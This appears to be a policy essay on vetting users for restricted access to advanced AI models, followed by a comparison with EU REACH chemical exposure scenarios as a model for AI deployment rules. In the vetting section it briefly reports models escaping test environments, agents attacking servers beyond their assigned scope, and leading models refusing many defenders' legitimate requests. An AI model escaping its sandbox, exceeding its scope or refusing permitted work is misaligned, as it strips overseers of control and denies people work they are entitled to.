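Malicious applicants are rare, which makes it hard to screen them out without rejecting many honest ones. Suppose a million people apply for access and 100 of them are malicious. A check catches 95 percent of the malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 5 percent of the honest ones. These rates are invented, but they would be a good result for a quick check of documents.

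| | Malicious | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted | 5 | 949,905 |
| Rejected | 95 | 49,995 |

The check reduces the share of malicious people from one in 10,000 applicants to about one in 190,000 users. But only one in 527 of the people it rejects is malicious, so a rejection is weak evidence of bad intent. Whether five malicious users are few enough depends on what the model can help them do. Five spammers would hardly matter, but one person able to shut down a power grid would.

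If everyone rejected appealed and went through a second, independent check with the same error rates, 47,495 more honest people would get in, leaving 2,500 outside. About five more malicious people would also get in, doubling the number of malicious people admitted. In practice, the second check would probably repeat some of the first one's mistakes, since a researcher without a passport would still not have one.

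The result changes if only organisations may apply, as in Anthropic's two higher tiers. Suppose 10,000 organisations with 75 users each apply, and one is a front for criminals. At the same error rates, the developer wrongly rejects 500 organisations and has a 5 percent chance of admitting the front. It can then review every rejection carefully. At two hours each, one person could review the 501 rejected organisations in about six months, while reviewing the 50,090 rejected individuals would take about 50 years.

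But the developer now checks employers instead of individual users. The 9,500 approved organisations have 712,500 users. If one in 10,000 were malicious, the same rate as among individual applicants, about 71 malicious people would have access. The real rate is probably much lower, because someone who wants to misuse a model has more reason to apply for it than to work at a bank that happens to have it. Even at a tenth of that rate there would be seven, more than the five who got past the check on individuals. Background checks by employers would reduce the number, but the developer has to trust employers to do them. Approving only organisations also excludes honest researchers who have no employer.

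### What vetting can't do

Restricted access works much like an operating domain for the one condition it covers, the identity of the user. The developer publishes the requirements and can check at login whether a user meets them. If a customer of Anthropic's developer platform puts too many people on one of the higher tiers, all its workspaces lose the special access until the customer is back within the limit. The ordinary model serves as a fallback, and the developer can withdraw access at any time.

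Restricting access helps less with the test plan. A developer that knows its users are security teams knows which tasks to test, and OpenAI tested GPT-5.6-Cyber on finding flaws and reporting them. On one of these tests the model did worse than the general-purpose Sol, which OpenAI attributes to its sometimes shorter, less detailed reports. But approved users can also ask GPT-5.6-Cyber about anything else, and checking their identity doesn't make its answers correct.

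If a developer offered a model only to licensed pharmacists, the model would still get the same doses wrong, but the pharmacists would catch more of the errors than parents would. Checking users' expertise can therefore make a release safer in a way that checking their honesty can't. Security teams can similarly often test a reported flaw by trying to reproduce it, though that doesn't help them with flaws the model missed.

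Vetting also doesn't stop a model from doing things its user never wanted. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks "whether from misuse or misalignment", and an identity check addresses only misuse. In August the company had to explain that GPT-5.6-Cyber had played no part in an earlier exploit of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*, refers to a summer of hacks in which models escaped their test environments.

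If an honest tester asks an agent to attack one server, the agent might go on to attack another. OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the scope that researchers set. It also advises customers to run such agents in isolated environments and to have software review risky actions before the agent takes them. Any deployer of an agent needs these limits on tools and permissions, whoever the users are.

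Someone who steals an approved account gets the approval with it. This is why OpenAI wants physical security keys and why Anthropic has made members replace the API keys their software uses at least every seven days. From 15 December, Anthropic won't accept API keys in Defense Access. OpenAI says its terms also make a customer pay for third-party claims if someone misuses the customer's approved credentials. That gives the customer a good reason to be careful, but it compensates people only after an attack.

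Insiders, such as the contractors who rated Claude's answers while its biological-weapons filters were off, are harder to stop because their logins are genuine. Giving customers results instead of direct access to the model limits what a thief or an insider can do. Some danger remains, because results such as a list of a company's unrepaired flaws are useful to an attacker.

### Who is left out

The most serious objection comes from defenders, whom the restrictions can also shut out. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools, at a time when about 200 organisations had them. Without access, a volunteer who maintains a widely used program might learn of a flaw only when someone exploits it. Axios reports that the leading models often refused requests from many defenders. Biologists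 had the same problem in August, when Anthropic still blocked professional biology questions on its Fable models and limited researchers to the weaker Opus models.

Anthropic replies that a restricted release gives defenders a head start. In June it expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. A few hundred organisations whose software is used by millions of people can repair a great deal in that time. The argument is good for the first months but weakens with each one, because the organisations still waiting for access are left exposed. The later tiers partly address the objection, and Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Defense Access within two days.

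The rules are also easier for some applicants to meet than for others. For Red Team Access, a small testing firm without the usual accreditation must have been registered for at least a year and have two certified testers, so a new firm has to wait even if its staff are excellent. OpenAI's programme isn't available in every region, and its support staff can't explain the checks behind a refusal. OpenAI had to remove some people's access because of a fault in its verification process, and made them apply again. The companies can fairly answer that a check anyone could pass would be useless, and that explaining each refusal would teach impostors what to change, but neither point justifies denying applicants a human reviewer.

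Restricted access can also distort competition. The first Mythos partners included the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, whose smaller rivals had to compete without the model. Anthropic also sells a security product that runs on Mythos. It may have chosen its partners purely for their reach, since fixing a flaw found by CrowdStrike protects a very large number of computers, but rivals cannot verify that. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best home for large security projects of this kind. Such a body could also choose who gets access, though it would need technical staff to judge applications.

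### Age limits

Developers can also restrict use by age. OpenAI refuses Daybreak access to anyone whose identity check shows that they are under 18. This requires no extra check, because the identity document already shows the applicant's date of birth.

Unlike the rest of the vetting, an age limit can protect the user as well as other people. It suits hazards that depend on who is asking, such as a 13-year-old treating a chatbot as her only friend, and it would apply to everything she asks. But an ordinary chat app has no document to check. The developer can ask for a date of birth, which a child can make up, or estimate age from the way people write. If an app had 100 million adult users and the estimate wrongly classed 1 percent of them as children, a million adults would have to prove their age or accept a restricted service. Checking everyone's documents would be more accurate, but adults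 would lose their anonymity even when asking about a rash, and a child could still borrow a parent's phone.

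## Identified uses and exposure scenarios in EU chemicals law

A solvent manufacturer can't check every use of its product. It sells drums of solvent to a paint company, which sells tins to car workshops and hardware shops, and other factories may use the same solvent to clean circuit boards or thin varnish. Like the developer of a general-purpose model, the manufacturer learns of many uses late or never. European Union law still requires it to show that the solvent is safe in each use it supports. This requirement is in Regulation 1907/2006 on the Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals (REACH).

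### From registration to a data sheet

Under the REACH article titled "No data, no market", anyone who makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year has to register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) before selling it. The registration includes summaries of safety studies, advice on safe use and a list of the uses the company supports. The company has to supply more test data at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes a year. Tonnage is a crude proxy for how many people will come into contact with a substance, much as EU lawmakers use training compute as a proxy for what a model can do.

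From 10 tonnes a year, the company must also write a chemical safety report, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for workplace safety. If the substance is hazardous, the company must include an estimate of how much of it people will be exposed to in each use and compare this with a level that should do no harm. ECHA's *Guidance on Information Requirements and Chemical Safety Assessment* (2016) describes this as a loop. If the estimate is too high, the company changes the conditions, for example by adding ventilation or shortening the task, and calculates again. If no realistic conditions control the risk, the company advises against the use and informs ECHA and its customers.

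The report has to cover the company's "identified uses", which include the uses a supplier intends and any use a direct customer has told it about in writing (EUR-Lex, 2015). A buyer of chemicals can therefore add to the supplier's list, whereas under the AI Act only the provider sets the intended purpose.

Companies describe uses with shared codes from ECHA's use descriptor system. The system has separate codes for product type, work process and the way the substance reaches the environment. Industrial spraying is process category 7, non-industrial spraying is 11, and applying a product by roller or brush is 10. Distinguishing spraying from brushing matters because a spray gun puts far more solvent into the air.

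For each use, or group of similar uses, the company then writes an exposure scenario, which lists the conditions under which it has calculated that the use is safe, such as the length of the task, the concentration of the product and the ventilation. The company supplies the scenarios with the product as an annex to its safety data sheet, the standard document on a chemical's hazards. Chemical companies call the combined document an extended safety data sheet.

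### A workshop without extraction

Suppose a solvent has a safe level of 50 milligrams per cubic metre of air, averaged over an eight-hour shift. Toxicologists might have derived this from a 90-day rat study in which the highest concentration without harm, adjusted to a worker's shift, was 1,250 mg/m³. They would divide that by 2.5 because people may be more sensitive than rats, by 5 because workers differ in sensitivity, and by 2 because a career lasts longer than 90 days, which makes a combined factor of 25. For the general public, which includes children and sick people, they would use 10 instead of 5.

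The supplier's scenario allows spraying with an extraction system that draws the vapour away. A car workshop buys the solvent but has no extraction.

| | Supplier's scenario | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Spraying, up to eight hours a day | Spraying, eight hours a day |
| Extraction | Yes | No |
| Solvent in the air | 30 mg/m³, predicted | 90 mg/m³, measured |
| Ratio to the safe level | 30/50 = 0.6 | 90/50 = 1.8 |

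The risk counts as controlled when the ratio is below 1, so the workshop is outside the scenario and above the safe level. Its painters won't necessarily fall ill, just as a robotaxi doesn't always crash when it leaves its operational design domain. An exposure of 90 mg/m³ is still only about a fourteenth of the level that did the rats no harm. But the supplier's safety argument doesn't cover the painters.

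ECHA's *About Exposure Scenarios* lists four options for a company in this position. The company can adopt the conditions in the scenario, ask its supplier to cover its use, write its own safety report, or change its supplier, substance or process.

The first option means installing extraction. Some suppliers also provide a method for trading one condition against another, which chemical companies call scaling. If average exposure is proportional to spraying time, the workshop could match the scenario's 30 mg/m³ by spraying for 2 hours 40 minutes a shift, since 90 × 2.67/8 = 30. This works only for harm that builds up over a shift. If the solvent makes people dizzy within minutes, it needs a separate limit for short peaks, and spraying for less time doesn't help.

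If the workshop prefers to ask, REACH's chapter on buyers, *Downstream Users* (2011), gives it the right to tell a supplier about its use in writing, with enough detail for the supplier to assess it. The supplier has to assess the use before its next delivery or within a month of the request, whichever is later. A supplier that can't include the use for health or environmental reasons has to give those reasons in writing to the workshop and to ECHA. It may keep selling the solvent as long as it provides the reasons with it.

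The workshop can also write its own chemical safety report, even for a use that its supplier advises against. Respirators that cut the painters' exposure tenfold would bring it down to 9 mg/m³, a ratio of 0.18, but other EU rules on chemicals at work would still require the employer to consider extraction before relying on masks. ECHA's *Preparing a downstream user chemical safety report (DU CSR)* (2019) gives three reasons a company might write its own report. It may want to keep a use confidential, it may think a use is safe although the supplier advises against it, or the supplier may be unwilling to help. The last reason suggests that the right to ask the supplier doesn't always work.

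A company that has to write its own report also has to notify ECHA before it starts or continues the use, with a short description of the use and its conditions. A company that uses less than a tonne of the substance a year in total needn't write the report, but it still has to notify ECHA and control the risk. Companies have six months to notify ECHA and twelve months to meet their other duties after they receive a data sheet with the substance's registration number.

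### What inspectors found

In 2017 inspectors from 29 European countries visited 898 companies to see whether this chain of information worked. ECHA's *REF-5 Project Report* (2018) states that about 18 percent of the companies had broken at least one of the rules checked. The sample was not representative, because each country chose which companies to visit, but the report is still a detailed record of how companies use exposure scenarios.

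Inspectors checked whether the information was present and consistent across documents, but mostly did not check whether it was correct. An ECHA team supporting them looked more closely at 50 chemical safety reports and 82 scenarios. It found missing scenarios, vague protective measures and doubtful exposure estimates. In some reports, companies had unknowingly used exposure models outside their operating domain, the range in which those models work. Many of these errors then reached customers, because in 63 percent of the cases checked the scenarios sent to them were exact copies of those in the safety report.

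Users had trouble finding the part that applied to them. About three quarters of suppliers sent the same scenarios to every customer, and a third of the data sheets with scenarios contained more than ten of them. Only 64 percent of the sheets with several scenarios had a table of contents. Inspectors also complained about conditions that a user can't verify, such as extraction that must reduce exposure by a stated percentage. The owner of the car workshop can see whether there is a fan, but to find out whether it removes two thirds of the vapour, he would have to hire somebody to measure the air with the fan on and off.

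The steps that depend on users taking the initiative worked worst. Of 519 companies that used chemicals, 24 percent had received no scenario for their substance, and almost none of those had asked why. Inspectors found about 36 companies, 10 percent of those checked on this point, working outside the conditions in their scenarios, and only one of them had written its own report. Mixers and distributors did a little better. About 43 percent had found a use missing from their supplier's list, and 30 percent of those had told the supplier.

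Cost may be part of the reason. A small workshop would probably have to pay a consultant to write an exposure assessment, while carrying on as before costs nothing until an inspector comes. Inspectors mostly responded with advice. They took 665 measures, of which 28 were fines, and started no prosecutions. The data sheets are also hard to read. TNO (2022), a Dutch research institute, found that experts in large companies can work with complex documents, but that smaller companies need shorter, plainer ones in addition to the data sheet.

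ECHA emphasised in its conclusions that many companies complied, and the figures partly support this. Among users that received scenarios and answered, 75 percent had applied the conditions unchanged and 46 percent had added further protection. Exposure scenarios therefore seem to work when they reach companies that can follow them as written, but the system is much weaker at dealing with companies that can't.

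Improvement has been slow. In an earlier project, from May 2011 to March 2012, inspectors found that 67 percent of 1,181 companies had broken at least one provision, according to Process Industry Informer. They checked different duties, including those on labelling, so the fall to 18 percent isn't a reliable measure of progress. *Interim Evaluation of the CSA programme, roadmap and Exchange Network* (Money and Northage, 2016) describes a joint programme that ECHA and industry set up in 2013 to improve scenarios, but in 2021 ECHA's team still found the same faults as in 2017. The next inspections of data sheets and workplace measures will take place in 2027, with a report in 2028, according to Freyr's *ECHA Announces Next EU-Wide REACH Enforcement Project Focused on Worker Chemical Safety* (2025).

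Between 2009 and 2025, ECHA also checked the registrations of more than 30 percent of the substances that companies had registered before 2019 at 100 tonnes a year or more (Eurofins' *Chemicals Monthly bulletin* (2026)). The other substances in that group have been on sale with data that only the companies have vouched for.

### The abandoned revision

The European Commission promised in 2020 to revise REACH. Its internal review board rejected a first draft in September 2025, and on 27 April 2026 Environment Commissioner Jessika Roswall told members of the European Parliament that the Commission would not propose a revision, as The National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026) reports. She argued that companies needed legal certainty, at a time when the industry was struggling with energy costs and Asian competition. According to Food Packaging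 Forum's *REACH reform suspended* (2026), industry groups welcomed the decision and civil society groups opposed it. The Commission can still make important changes to the technical annexes without Parliament.

The rules for mixtures may still change. Suppose the painters breathe three solvents, each from a different supplier and each at a ratio of 0.6. Every supplier has shown that its own product is safe. But if the three solvents harm the liver in the same way, their effects add up, and the combined ratio is 1.8. *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?* (Lorusso, 2026) describes proposals for a "mixture assessment factor" to deal with this. In the simplest version, regulators would tighten every limit by the same factor. With a factor of 3, each solvent would have to stay below a ratio of one third. A newer version would divide the acceptable total among the substances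 according to how much each contributes. EU law currently requires neither version.

Deployers of AI systems have a similar problem when they combine parts that different companies tested separately. A model, a search tool and a speech recogniser may each be reliable enough alone, but a caller can still get the wrong answer because a small error in one part can cause a large error in the next. Deployers have no ratio for each part that they could add up to assess the combination.

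### Registered uses for a language model

If EU lawmakers applied the same duties to general-purpose models, developers would register each model with a list of identified uses. For each hazardous use, they would publish the conditions under which they had tested the model.

For the pharmacy app, the scenario might cover questions about 40 non-prescription products, asked by adults in English or German. Users would enter the amounts already taken in a form, and software would supply the label text. The developer would give the error rate measured under those conditions. A pharmacy in Cologne that wanted to offer the app in Turkish would be outside the scenario. It could drop Turkish, ask the developer to test it, or run its own tests and report the new use to a regulator.

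An acceptable-use policy would let the pharmacy offer Turkish without asking anyone. Rules like those of REACH would also allow an unlisted use, but somebody would have to assess it and take responsibility for the result. Developers wouldn't need to foresee every use, because each deployer would contribute what it knows about its own customers.

Such rules would also limit what a developer can achieve with a disclaimer, such as the exclusion of recruitment under the AI Act. If the rule for solvents applied, an employer could ask the seller of a chat assistant to assess its use for ranking job applicants. The seller would have to do so, or explain in writing to the employer and the regulator why it considered the use unsafe. This duty might be heavy, since a developer with 300,000 business customers would receive 3,000 requests a year, or about twelve every working day, if one customer in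 a hundred asked. Chemical suppliers share this work along the chain, since a paint company can write the scenario for its own customers.

Under the duty to report unlisted uses, regulators would learn who the deployer was and the conditions of use before the use began. They don't have this information now, and a developer's logs record a use only after it has started. The 2017 inspections suggest that few deployers would report unless reporting was easy or the regulator could detect those who didn't. A developer could make reporting easy by asking business customers to choose from the list of registered uses when they open an account.

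REACH has an equivalent of restricted access. A company that notifies ECHA can supply a substance to listed customers for product research for five years without registering it. ECHA can require that only those customers' staff handle the substance and that none of it reaches the public. A developer could similarly give a new model to named partners while gathering the evidence for a list of uses.

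These rules would perform the first two functions of an operating domain fairly well, since the supplier states the conditions for each use in advance and tests for them. The deployer would be responsible for checking the conditions during operation. REACH has no fallback, because a workshop that departs from its scenario gets a deadline while its spray gun keeps working. A pharmacy's software could provide one by refusing messages in languages the scenario doesn't cover.

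EU chemicals law has a good way of narrowing a substance's permitted domain, which is to restrict particular uses. Since 2007 it has barred suppliers from selling glue or spray paint to the public if it contains 0.1 percent or more of toluene, a solvent that affects the brain. Factories can still use toluene. Regulators could ban one use and allow others because the law has categories for uses, just as Waymo's permit has a category for freeways.

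### No dose, no fixed use, no firm

Exposure scenarios depend on a scale of dose. Chemists can measure the solvent that rats and painters breathe in the same unit, and more solvent is worse than less, so a supplier that has shown 30 mg/m³ to be safe has also shown 20 to be safe. A language model's answers can't be ordered this way. A tester could decide that one wrong dose in 1,000 answers is tolerable, measure 0.6 in 1,000, and report a ratio of 0.6. This looks like the solvent's ratio, but it counts an answer that makes a customer wait an hour longer than she needs to the same as one that approves 5,000 mg at once. The rate also depends on which questions customers ask. If each customer asked half as many questions, there would be about half as many errors, but no single answer would be any safer.

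A few AI hazards may turn out to depend on dose. If long daily conversations with a chatbot companion make some people lonelier, researchers could look for the number of hours at which the harm begins. An app could count those hours more easily than a workshop can measure the chemicals in its air.

Test results also go out of date sooner for models than for chemicals. Toluene from two plants is the same substance, so REACH lets companies register it jointly and share tests, and a good study from 1990 is still useful. Developers replace models every few months, and a customer can learn little about one company's model from another company's results. A regulator that reviewed models as slowly as ECHA has reviewed registrations would be checking models that had been out of use for ten years.

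A workshop owner reads an exposure scenario once, before spray painting starts, and the task stays the same while the painter works. Someone using the pharmacy's app may, within five minutes, ask whether it sells sunscreen, describe a rash, mention that she is breastfeeding, and ask for help with a letter to her landlord. Only some of these uses would have a scenario, and the software would have to detect each change as it happened, using another model that can also be wrong.

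Most of the duties in REACH fall on firms. Under the definition on EUR-Lex, a consumer is not a downstream user, so someone painting a chair at home has no duty to follow an exposure scenario and no right to have his use assessed. Developers of chat apps serve hundreds of millions of consumers directly, with no firm in between to notice that a use is unlisted. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can pass the model on without its scenarios. REACH counts supplying a product for free as placing it on the market, so a law modelled on it would cover the developer's own release, but it would be hard to enforce against everyone who made a copy.

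Suppliers of household products have to assess consumer use themselves. They can't count on an extraction system in a living room, so they have to build the protection into the product, for example by lowering the concentration or selling smaller tins. The developer of a chat app would have the same task for questions about children's medicines. The app could show the label and a pharmacist's number instead of calculating a dose, but this would work only when the app recognised the question, whereas a tin with less solvent is safer even for someone who never reads the instructions.
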